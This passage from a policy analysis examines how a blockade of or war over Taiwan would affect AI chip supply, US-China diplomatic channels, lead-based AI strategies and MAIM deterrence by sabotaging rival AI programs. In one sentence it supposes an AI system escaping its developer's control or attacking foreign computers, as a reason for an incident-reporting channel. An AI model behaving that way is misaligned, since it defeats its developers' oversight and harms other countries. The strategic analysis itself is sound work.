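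Chinese developers would have to use domestic chips they have tried to avoid. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Epoch AI blames buggy, poorly documented software, but thinks Chinese companies can train on domestic chips at a higher cost when they have no choice.

### The case that China gains

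*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposes the MAIM deterrence regime, argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. The argument is about new chips. If Nvidia lost 90% of its 2026 output, it would be left with 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 3 times Huawei's output, down from 26 times. Huawei would lose little, since export controls have already cut it off from TSMC.

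America's advantage in compute has also given it only a small lead in models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that most observers measure the lead in months. A cutoff could delay American developers by longer than that. Chinese developers might not catch up during the delay, because they would lose their rented compute and probably most of their access to American models, which American companies accuse them of copying. But knowledge of better algorithms spreads more easily than chips do, and slower American progress would be easier for Chinese developers to keep up with.

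A rough projection estimates how long the American stock of chips might remain an advantage. It assumes that a war starts at the beginning of 2027, when American companies hold 35 million H100-equivalents and China holds 3 million. American companies then receive 3 million a year, a tenth of the world's recent annual additions. China adds 1 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 5 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range of 12 to 18 million for Huawei, and the 2029 figure is a guess.

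By the end of 2030, the American advantage would have shrunk from about 12 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. At the same rates, China would catch up in late 2032, or sooner once American chips from 2025 and 2026 began to wear out. If production for American companies grew by 50% a year instead of staying flat, it would reach 15 million in 2031, and the lead could survive. The projection is generous to China, because Huawei's suppliers would have to carry out their most ambitious expansion during a war, without foreign equipment and perhaps under attack.

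*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation based on *AI 2027*'s numbers, has China catching up much sooner. It assumes that an invasion in November 2026 cuts the supply of chips to American companies by a factor of 18. If progress is proportional to compute, China's leading developer catches up in late 2028, even though the US government gives its own leading developer the compute of its rivals. Without that pooling, China catches up about eight months earlier. If progress depends only on the square root of compute, America's early lead matters more, and it lasts unless China steals one of America's best models.

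The simulation's weak point is its assumption that Chinese compute will keep growing fivefold each year after the invasion. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's annual output will hardly grow between 2026 and 2028. But the optimistic forecast for 2030 implies that output would roughly quadruple each year from 2028 to 2030, so a similar simulation starting in 2028 would be more believable.

### What would decide between the two cases?

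The case for an American advantage is stronger if a war starts before 2028, and the case for a Chinese advantage gets stronger the longer Taiwan's production stays offline. Memory production is the most useful thing to watch in China. In the forecasts behind Epoch AI's estimates, CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, raises its monthly output of wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. If CXMT falls well short, Huawei can't reach the projected numbers. If a Chinese company trains a leading model entirely on domestic chips, the software problem will look much less serious.

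For the United States, the outcome depends mainly on how soon factories outside Taiwan can package accelerators as well as make the dies. It also depends on whether AI research passes the 15% threshold before a war. If it does, the side with the larger stock of chips could pull ahead with few new ones, which would favor the United States.

### Chip access as the price of peace

Taiwan's chips could also become part of a settlement. Sosis suggests that China might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands to win concessions without invading. The United States might then loosen its export controls, or even let China use technology from TSMC or ASML. A US government that didn't expect much from advanced AI might see this as a small concession, or as a new market for American companies.

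The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that one such concession, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In the projection above, those chips would roughly double China's stock of computing power at the start of 2027. Measured in compute alone, the deal would still be a good trade for the United States if it reopened Taiwan's factories, because the world would regain about 27 million H100-equivalents a year and most of them would go to American companies.

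Access to manufacturing would be a much larger concession. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, in discussing countries that might leave a treaty, that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a country with its own chip factories can keep making more. Renting out compute in American data centers would be the easiest concession to reverse, because the owner could cut off access the day a blockade resumed.

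Any such deal would face the commitment problem that can cause preventive wars. China could accept the chips and later resume the blockade with a stronger AI industry, and the United States could restore its export controls once Taiwan's factories were running again. Delivering the chips in small batches for as long as the shipping lanes stayed open would reduce both risks, but it would also reward China with a steady supply of chips for a threat it could repeat.

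## Do diplomatic channels between the United States and China survive a crisis?

The American and Chinese governments have exchanged urgent messages in every crisis since they established relations in 1979, though sometimes only after days of unanswered calls. Regular talks have been much less reliable. Since 1995, one government or the other has broken off or sharply cut military dialogue at least six times, for periods of a few months to about two years. Four of those six cases were over Taiwan. A crisis short of war tends to stop negotiation but only delay emergency messages, and the channel premise requires both kinds of communication.

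### What stopped, and for how long

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two presidents had had a direct telephone link since 1998, but American officials at first struggled to get anyone senior in Beijing to take a call. The US ambassador ended the standoff with a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing. This wording let Beijing present the letter as an apology while Washington could deny that it was one.

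The American side then cut contact. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld required case-by-case approval for meetings with the Chinese military, and the annual defense talks did not resume until December 2002.

After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022, China canceled three military forums and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and drug trafficking. It did not close embassies or cut off contact between the presidents. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November and agreed to resume climate talks, but the military talks had not resumed when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023.

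Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. On February 4, the day an American fighter shot it down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The Chinese defense ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. Quieter contacts soon resumed. Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later, and the CIA director traveled to Beijing in May.

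| Crisis | What stopped | Who stopped it | Resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 collision | Annual defense talks | United States | December 2002 | 20 months |
| 2022 Pelosi visit | Climate talks | China | November 2022 | 3 months |
| 2022 Pelosi visit | Defense policy talks | China | January 2024 | 17 months |
| 2022 Pelosi visit | Talks on safety at sea | China | April 2024 | 20 months |
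| 2022 Pelosi visit | Talks between regional commanders | China | September 2024 | 25 months |
| 2023 balloon | Secretary of state's visit | United States | June 2023 | 4 months |

The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restore them at their summit in California in November 2023. The first meetings took place two to ten months later.

Six breaks in the 32 years from 1995 to 2026 amount to a yearly risk of about 19%. By the formula used earlier for war, the chance of at least one break is about 46% over three years and 87% over ten. These are rough numbers from a small sample, and a break in military talks is much less serious than a complete loss of contact. But anyone planning a decade of continuous cooperation should expect an interruption.

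Talks can stop even without a crisis. The United States and China began talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

### AI talks from Geneva to Washington

The AI channel grew out of efforts to repair relations after the balloon incident. Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their California meeting, and officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

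In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification, but it came only four months after China suspended arms control talks. Leaders can sometimes agree on a narrow commitment even while the talks that would normally produce it are suspended.

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argue such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, the United States would have a self-interested reason to keep the talks going when relations were bad.

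The next session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The 28-month gap since the Geneva talks was the result of a change of president and a trade war, not any single crisis.

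At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue in November, create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other. The militaries promised to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

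### Did the promised session and signing happen?

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that the November AI session took place or that anyone signed the military memorandum. Either could have happened quietly. The Chinese commerce ministry disclosed the September AI session only afterward, at a routine press briefing.

The limited evidence suggests that the AI dialogue has been delayed. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that on October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to another department. On November 24, after the leaders had met again in Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for that month in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin.

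The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing a South China Morning Post report, blamed the slow progress on disagreements within the US administration. If that's correct, the delay had nothing to do with Taiwan. Signing the memorandum would be a modest achievement, because the two militaries already have a 1998 agreement on maritime safety talks, a 2008 defense telephone link, and two 2014 memoranda, one on exercises and one on encounters at sea and in the air. All of these were in place when China canceled the talks in 2022.

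The US and Chinese militaries are at least meeting. Their crisis-communication working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The US government describes the meeting as annual, but the Chinese defense ministry counts it as the fourth, according to a statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The two militaries first held such talks in 2020, so if the count starts there, they have skipped several years.

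### Shenzhen

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

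After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He listed this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report that mentions neither the AI session nor the memorandum. The principle is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent was speaking in a television interview. In the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control. Without a shared text, it's hard to know whether the two governments think they agreed to the same thing.

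The Shenzhen summit was a mild test of the direct channel between the two leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over spying allegations that Beijing denied. The summit went ahead anyway, whereas in 2023 a balloon had stopped a visit by the US secretary of state. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting.

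| Channel | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings | Operating; three in 2026 and a fourth due in Miami in mid-December |
| Military crisis-communication group | Operating; met in early November |
| Board of Trade | Operating; first met by video on November 13 |
| AI dialogue | Met in September; no report of a second session |
| AI incident channel | Announced; no public sign that it is in use |
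| Military memorandum | Promised; no report of a signature |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Described by Bessent; no published joint text |

Most of the diplomatic channels in operation are led by the presidents or deal with trade. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the AI incident channel or what would follow an alert. A hotline needs trained people at both ends who know which messages to pass on and to whom.

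Disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt the AI dialogue. It began within the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If the truce collapsed, negotiators might have to move the dialogue to another forum at a time when they no longer wanted to meet.

Taiwan is the more serious risk. China's foreign ministry calls the AI dialogue "integral" to a constructive relationship with the United States, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in that relationship. Together, these statements give Chinese officials a ready justification for suspending the AI dialogue in a dispute over Taiwan, though they don't prove that China would do so. Chinese officials used a similar justification to suspend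 arms control talks in 2024.

The leaders' rapport can't be counted on for long either. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### What lasted during the Cold War

People who argue that crises open channels usually cite the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. Messages between the leaders had to pass through embassies, translators and code clerks. One long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took around twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had Moscow radio broadcast his answer to save time.

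The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which entered service that August. The same month, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Cuban missile crisis sped up diplomacy that had already begun. Negotiators had worked on a test ban since 1958, and American officials had proposed better emergency communications before the missiles were found.

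After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that he had signed six months earlier. The Senate never ratified it. Formal talks on nuclear arms did not resume until November 1981. The Soviets walked out two years later over new American missiles in Europe and returned in March 1985.

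Other channels kept working throughout. The hotline stayed open, and in July 1984, during the Soviet walkout, the two governments agreed to add fax machines to it. Their navies continued to hold annual reviews under a 1972 agreement to prevent incidents at sea, and a joint commission that handled complaints about treaty compliance kept meeting. Both sides also broadly kept to the SALT II limits until 1986.

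The channels that lasted were technical, took little to maintain and served each side's own interests. A Soviet captain had as much reason as an American one to avoid a collision. Officers who knew the subject ran the naval reviews with little publicity, so canceling them would have reduced safety while sending only a weak political message. Arms talks were prominent and depended on domestic approval, so suspending them was an obvious way to protest without using force.

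An AI incident channel probably has a better chance of surviving a crisis than an AI dialogue, because a warning that an AI system had escaped its developer's control or was attacking foreign computers would be useful to the recipient whatever was happening around Taiwan. A dialogue about testing methods is easier to postpone. An agreement that needed inspections would probably be even more vulnerable.

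Chinese leaders have often treated military talks as a reward for good behavior, and Chinese officials have objected that crisis guardrails would make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Soviet leaders also used talks as leverage, but they wanted the safety arrangements enough to keep them out of the bargaining, which weakens the comparison with China. The United States has caused problems by limiting contact too, as Rumsfeld's restrictions showed.

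Some calls probably go unanswered because Chinese commanders often can't speak for their government until the party leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from Bill Clinton. The recent purges of China's top commanders could make such delays worse.

### Closed first, opened later

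Crises have both closed and opened diplomatic channels, often in that order. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and a summit in Paris collapsed within weeks. In 2023, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. In both cases the intrusion was a public affront, and meeting the other side would have looked weak. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev badly enough to outweigh that concern, but they still took eight months to agree on a hotline.

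Fear of an attack can also lead the two militaries to talk without publicity. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The Chinese general took the calls, and neither government had to explain to its public why they were talking.

The best precedent for a crisis over Taiwan is that of 1995 and 1996. China recalled its ambassador and postponed military visits after the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University. Chinese forces then fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In the following two years, the governments exchanged state visits, set up the presidential telephone link and signed the maritime safety agreement. They created these channels,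 like the AI talks that followed the balloon incident, while relations were recovering and both sides wanted to show that they had improved.

A blockade of Taiwan would probably start with the same closures, because suspending talks is one of the quickest ways for either government to show anger. Leaders and ambassadors would have strong reasons to keep exchanging messages, especially once ships or aircraft were lost. However, the Cuban crisis ended within weeks, and the 1995–96 crisis involved missile tests but no fighting. A blockade could last for months, and the regular talks might not resume until well after it ended.

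## How do plans to outpace or deter China fare in a conflict?

Plans that rely on an American lead in AI could probably survive a blockade of a few months. A long war would do them more harm, both because chips would be scarce and because a government at war has little incentive to use its lead to work on safety. Fighting over Taiwan would also cause problems for plans that rely on threats of sabotage, because attacks on data centers would become more likely but would be hard for either side to recognize as warnings about AI.

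### From a chip advantage to a good outcome

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the basic strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI "by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly," and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use that advantage to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off joining than competing. The technology analyst Paul Triolo quotes the passage in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) as an example of what he thinks is wrong with American policy.

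In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, export controls limit the number of chips available to China, while American and allied factories make more each year. If Washington tightened the controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to a study Anthropic cites. Developers with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and they increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. By 2028, America leads by 12 to 24 months. China would not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set the rules.

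America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, follows much the same logic. It calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, sales of complete American AI systems to allies, and more chip manufacturing at home. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies also pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains, because no country can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

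| Step | Does it need Taiwan's chips? | Does it need peace? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls limit China's compute | No | No; a war would probably tighten them |
| American developers keep adding chips | Yes | Yes, until factories elsewhere can replace Taiwan's |
| More compute produces a long lead in models | Yes, though installed chips would help for a while | Partly; armed forces might take compute from research |
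| The lead leaves time for safety work and rules | No | Yes |
| Exports of American AI win over other countries | Yes; there must be chips to spare | Partly |
| The lead persuades Beijing to cooperate | Only to keep the lead | Yes |

Most of Anthropic's recommendations concern the first step, limiting what China can buy, rent or copy. But America's lead also depends on its own chip supply, which export controls can't provide. Amodei's essay is better on this point because it makes a secure supply chain part of the strategy. The Action Plan's call for domestic manufacturing addresses the same weakness, though slowly.

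The final steps are doubtful even in peacetime. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate. That country would still have to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth or military power.

### If China blockades Taiwan

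The four-month blockade considered earlier would leave the world's stock of AI chips about three months behind schedule after a year. China would lose some compute too, so the lead should shrink by less than three months. A lead of 12 to 24 months could absorb that loss, but the present lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more, leaves much less margin. The plan is therefore most fragile now, before its policies have had time to work.

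Data center owners could probably bear the cost of a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. In the model, opening three months late costs the owner about $178 million, and opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the value. They were studying delays from slow permits and grid connections, but late chips would postpone revenue in the same way. The model covers one late data center in an otherwise normal market, so it leaves out the financial panic that a blockade might cause.

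American AI exports would suffer sooner. American companies short of chips would keep what they had for their own use, and the government would probably insist on it. Anthropic wants American AI to become the foundation of other countries' economies, and in its unfavorable scenario Huawei and Alibaba win many customers in those countries with older, cheaper hardware. A blockade could push some countries toward Chinese suppliers even if every export control worked. Huawei makes so few chips that it might have little to sell them, but customers can download Chinese AI models for free and run them on hardware they already own.

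Plan B in *AI 2040* needs fewer new chips because the United States would gain time by sabotaging China's AI program. If both countries slowed down, American researchers could still use their installed chips for safety work. But the sabotage would also make China more likely to blockade Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of new chips. A blockade would be an obvious way to retaliate, since it would hurt American AI without an attack on American soil, and Beijing could present it as a matter of Chinese sovereignty.

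A diplomatic rupture without a blockade would affect these plans least. American companies would still get their chips, and the main setback would be that Washington could not use its lead as leverage until talks resumed.

### If the war goes on for years

A war that removed 90% of new chips for two years might delay AI progress by 10 to 21 months, which is most of the lead over China that Anthropic hopes for. The lead might still last through the war, because China would start with far less compute and lose what it rents abroad. But the lead would stop growing, and Anthropic's favorable scenario depends on it widening each year.

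The greater danger is that a war would undermine the lead's purpose, which is to allow time for testing and regulation. Anthropic worries that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A war would create the same pressure even if the United States were two years ahead. Commanders who were losing ships would want the newest model at once, because they would expect a year of safety tests to lead to avoidable casualties.

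In a war, whether the United States used a lead over China to slow AI development would depend on a few officials who were trying to win. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The United States began building it for fear that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had learned that Germany was nowhere near a working bomb, but the project continued at full speed. A war could help safety in other ways. If the government merged the leading AI laboratories, they would stop racing one another and would probably guard their models better against theft.

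Plan B would hardly exist as a separate plan in a war. It assumes that the United States can sabotage Chinese AI gradually and judge the response at each stage. In an open war, commanders on both sides would have fewer reasons to spare each other's data centers.

### Does denying chips to China endanger Taiwan?

Triolo's main objection to the lead strategy is that it could cause a conflict that would ruin it. He argues that if Beijing believed American companies were approaching AGI with processors made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered. He blames this risk on both the export controls and the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a decisive advantage.

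Domino Theory similarly argues that as long as China is short of compute, it has a reason to exploit Taiwan's central position before America's lead becomes insurmountable. In May 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government think tank, said publicly that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in 2025, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted that a Chinese satellite system was watching the science park where TSMC has its headquarters and eight fabs. These episodes show that some Chinese officials and advisers connect chips with coercion, but they are weak evidence about Xi's plans, since an embassy can post a threat just to gain leverage in trade talks.

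Supporters of chip controls reply that selling the chips would arm a rival. Jake Sullivan, who designed the Biden administration's controls, argued that if China's main problem is too little computing power, selling it powerful chips would solve that. Amodei has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from China. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge."

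Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for sales to China on different grounds. He told Trump that a total ban would send all of China's spending to Huawei, while limited sales would keep Chinese companies buying from Nvidia. Huang has an obvious commercial interest. Domino Theory also finds a tension in his position, because he tells Americans that AI will give superpowers to whoever leads but describes China's uses of it as benign.

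Selling chips to China might make Taiwan safer if Chinese companies came to rely on a steady supply from TSMC's factories, because China would then lose more by attacking. But chips already delivered would keep working during a war, so a large shipment could help China withstand the loss of new supply if it blockaded Taiwan. Small, regular deliveries would keep China dependent.

China may not want that dependence anyway. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department revised its rules to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China if buyers disclose their cloud customers and total sales stay below half of American sales. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip and barred American AI chips from state-funded data centers. Some Chinese commentators call such offers "sugar-coated bullets," a Mao-era phrase.

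If chip denial added half a percentage point to a yearly conflict risk of 4%, the risk over ten years would rise from 34% to 37%. Supporters of the controls could reasonably accept that increase if they thought a Chinese lead in AI would be disastrous, but they should count it against the controls. Anthropic discusses the worry that export controls speed up China's chip industry, but not the worry that they endanger Taiwan.

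The added risk is probably small today. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that American policy could provoke it into doing so. If that is right, the danger to Taiwan would grow as the strategy of outpacing China succeeded, because each American breakthrough would give Chinese leaders more reason to believe they were losing.

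### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that any great power would let a rival get far ahead in AI. They propose MAIM, a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI programs. Attacks would escalate from espionage and covert interference, such as an insider corrupting a model's training, to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

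Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's dangerous AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage can therefore work even if nobody can prove who was behind it. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

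To make such threats at the right moment, each side needs to know how many chips the other has, where they are, and whether the other is using them to train a dangerous system or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend inspections and other forms of transparency. They also want companies to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

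Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that chips and data centers are visible from outside but new algorithms are not. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little hardware. Research is also spread over many laboratories, a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the spying itself could be mistaken for theft or preparation for an attack. With incomplete information, a state might sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

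Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages states to improve visibility. They expect the recursive phase to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but a less convincing one for preferring it to a plan that avoids the race in some other way.

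In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage may not persuade a country to stop its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, force its owners to spend heavily on protection, and steer them toward less alarming methods.

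In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%.

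### Why MAIM needs a peaceful starting point

A cyberattack on a data center can serve as a warning only if the two countries are not already attacking each other for other reasons. The target also has to believe that the attacks will stop if it changes its AI program. And both governments need something to lose from further escalation, as they do when they are still at peace.

A blockade of Taiwan would weaken all of these conditions even before any fighting began. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade would do this, so in its effects it would be one of the strongest forms of sabotage available to China. American officials might suspect that AI was the real motive even if China imposed the blockade over a Taiwanese election. If China's aim was to stop an American AI project, it would have to say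 so and specify what the United States must do to end the blockade.

Fabs could also be sabotaged more quietly. Domino Theory suggests that hackers using advanced AI could degrade TSMC's production without the political consequences of a missile attack. Such sabotage would delay American AI, but it would not deter anyone while it stayed hidden. Rendall and colleagues add that, because of secret cyberattacks, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

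A breakdown in diplomacy would do more damage to MAIM than to the lead strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the limits of acceptable AI development are vague, and rely on continuing talks to clarify them. If the talks fail, they say, a state can use early attacks to signal that its rival has gone too far. China has repeatedly suspended military talks in disputes over Taiwan, so the two sides might lose their safest way to communicate just when they most needed it.

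### Could sabotage still be a limited signal during a war?

Countries at war sometimes observe limits. During the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed out of China, and Chinese aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan. Neither side needed a treaty, because a border is a simple limit that both could recognize. In a war over Taiwan, the obvious limit would be for the United States and China not to attack each other's homeland. An attack on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would break that limit, whatever the attacker meant to signal.

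The target would also struggle to tell AI deterrence from ordinary warfare. In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts of $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Domino Theory, and some of their models now run on military platforms. The same data center might train a new model and analyze drone footage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares such sites to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also describes attacks without explosives, including propaganda that inflames local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects that serve them.

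*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets if armed forces used their work. Under the usual legal test, a building is a legal target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data center that served only chatbots would probably not be a legal target, but an attacker might not know what was running inside.

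A government at war might move several companies' chips into one national project to make up for lost supply, and its rival could easily mistake this for the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent. The mistake would be harder to correct in wartime, because each side would be hunting the other's spies and trying to blind its satellites.

Delaney remarks that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan. The table adjusts the estimates to illustrate how such a war might change them. Its wartime numbers are invented, and assume that China becomes more willing to attack and the United States less willing to back down, since backing down would mostly no longer serve its main purpose of avoiding a war.

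| | Delaney's estimate | Illustration for a war |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 70% | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI | 60% | 90% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | 20% |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 25% | 13% |
| China attacks and the United States does not back down | 17% | 50% |

With these numbers, attacks on AI become more common while successful deterrence becomes half as likely. The result depends heavily on the third row. Both governments would still want to avoid a nuclear war, which might make the United States more cautious than assumed in the table. One leader could also tell the other that an attack was aimed at one training run and would not be repeated if the training stopped. This might work during a tense blockade, but it is hard to imagine either leader believing it after weeks of missile strikes.

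### The strikes on Gulf data centers

The war in Iran has shown that AI infrastructure can be attacked in wartime. In 2026, an Iranian Shahed drone hit an Amazon Web Services data center, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Iran's military also publicly threatened other sites, including OpenAI's Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million, and many ordinary commercial policies exclude war.

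The UAE would normally be the most profitable of the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. A short war that delayed construction by six months would push its returns 1.7% below those of the United States. A longer war that delayed construction by a year would put it in sixth place, 7.8% behind. These scenarios assume yearly insurance premiums of 0.5% and 1% of the investment. The quoted price is 5% of the amount covered, so the losses could be larger if owners insured most of what they had built.

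The strikes are good evidence that a country at war will treat commercial data centers as targets. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a particular AI project. Iran was also attacking sites in neighboring countries, within range of cheap drones, and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from the UAE. China would take a far greater risk by striking data centers in Texas. American-owned data centers in Japan or Southeast Asia would be more like those in the Gulf, and plans that spread compute among allies should account for that.

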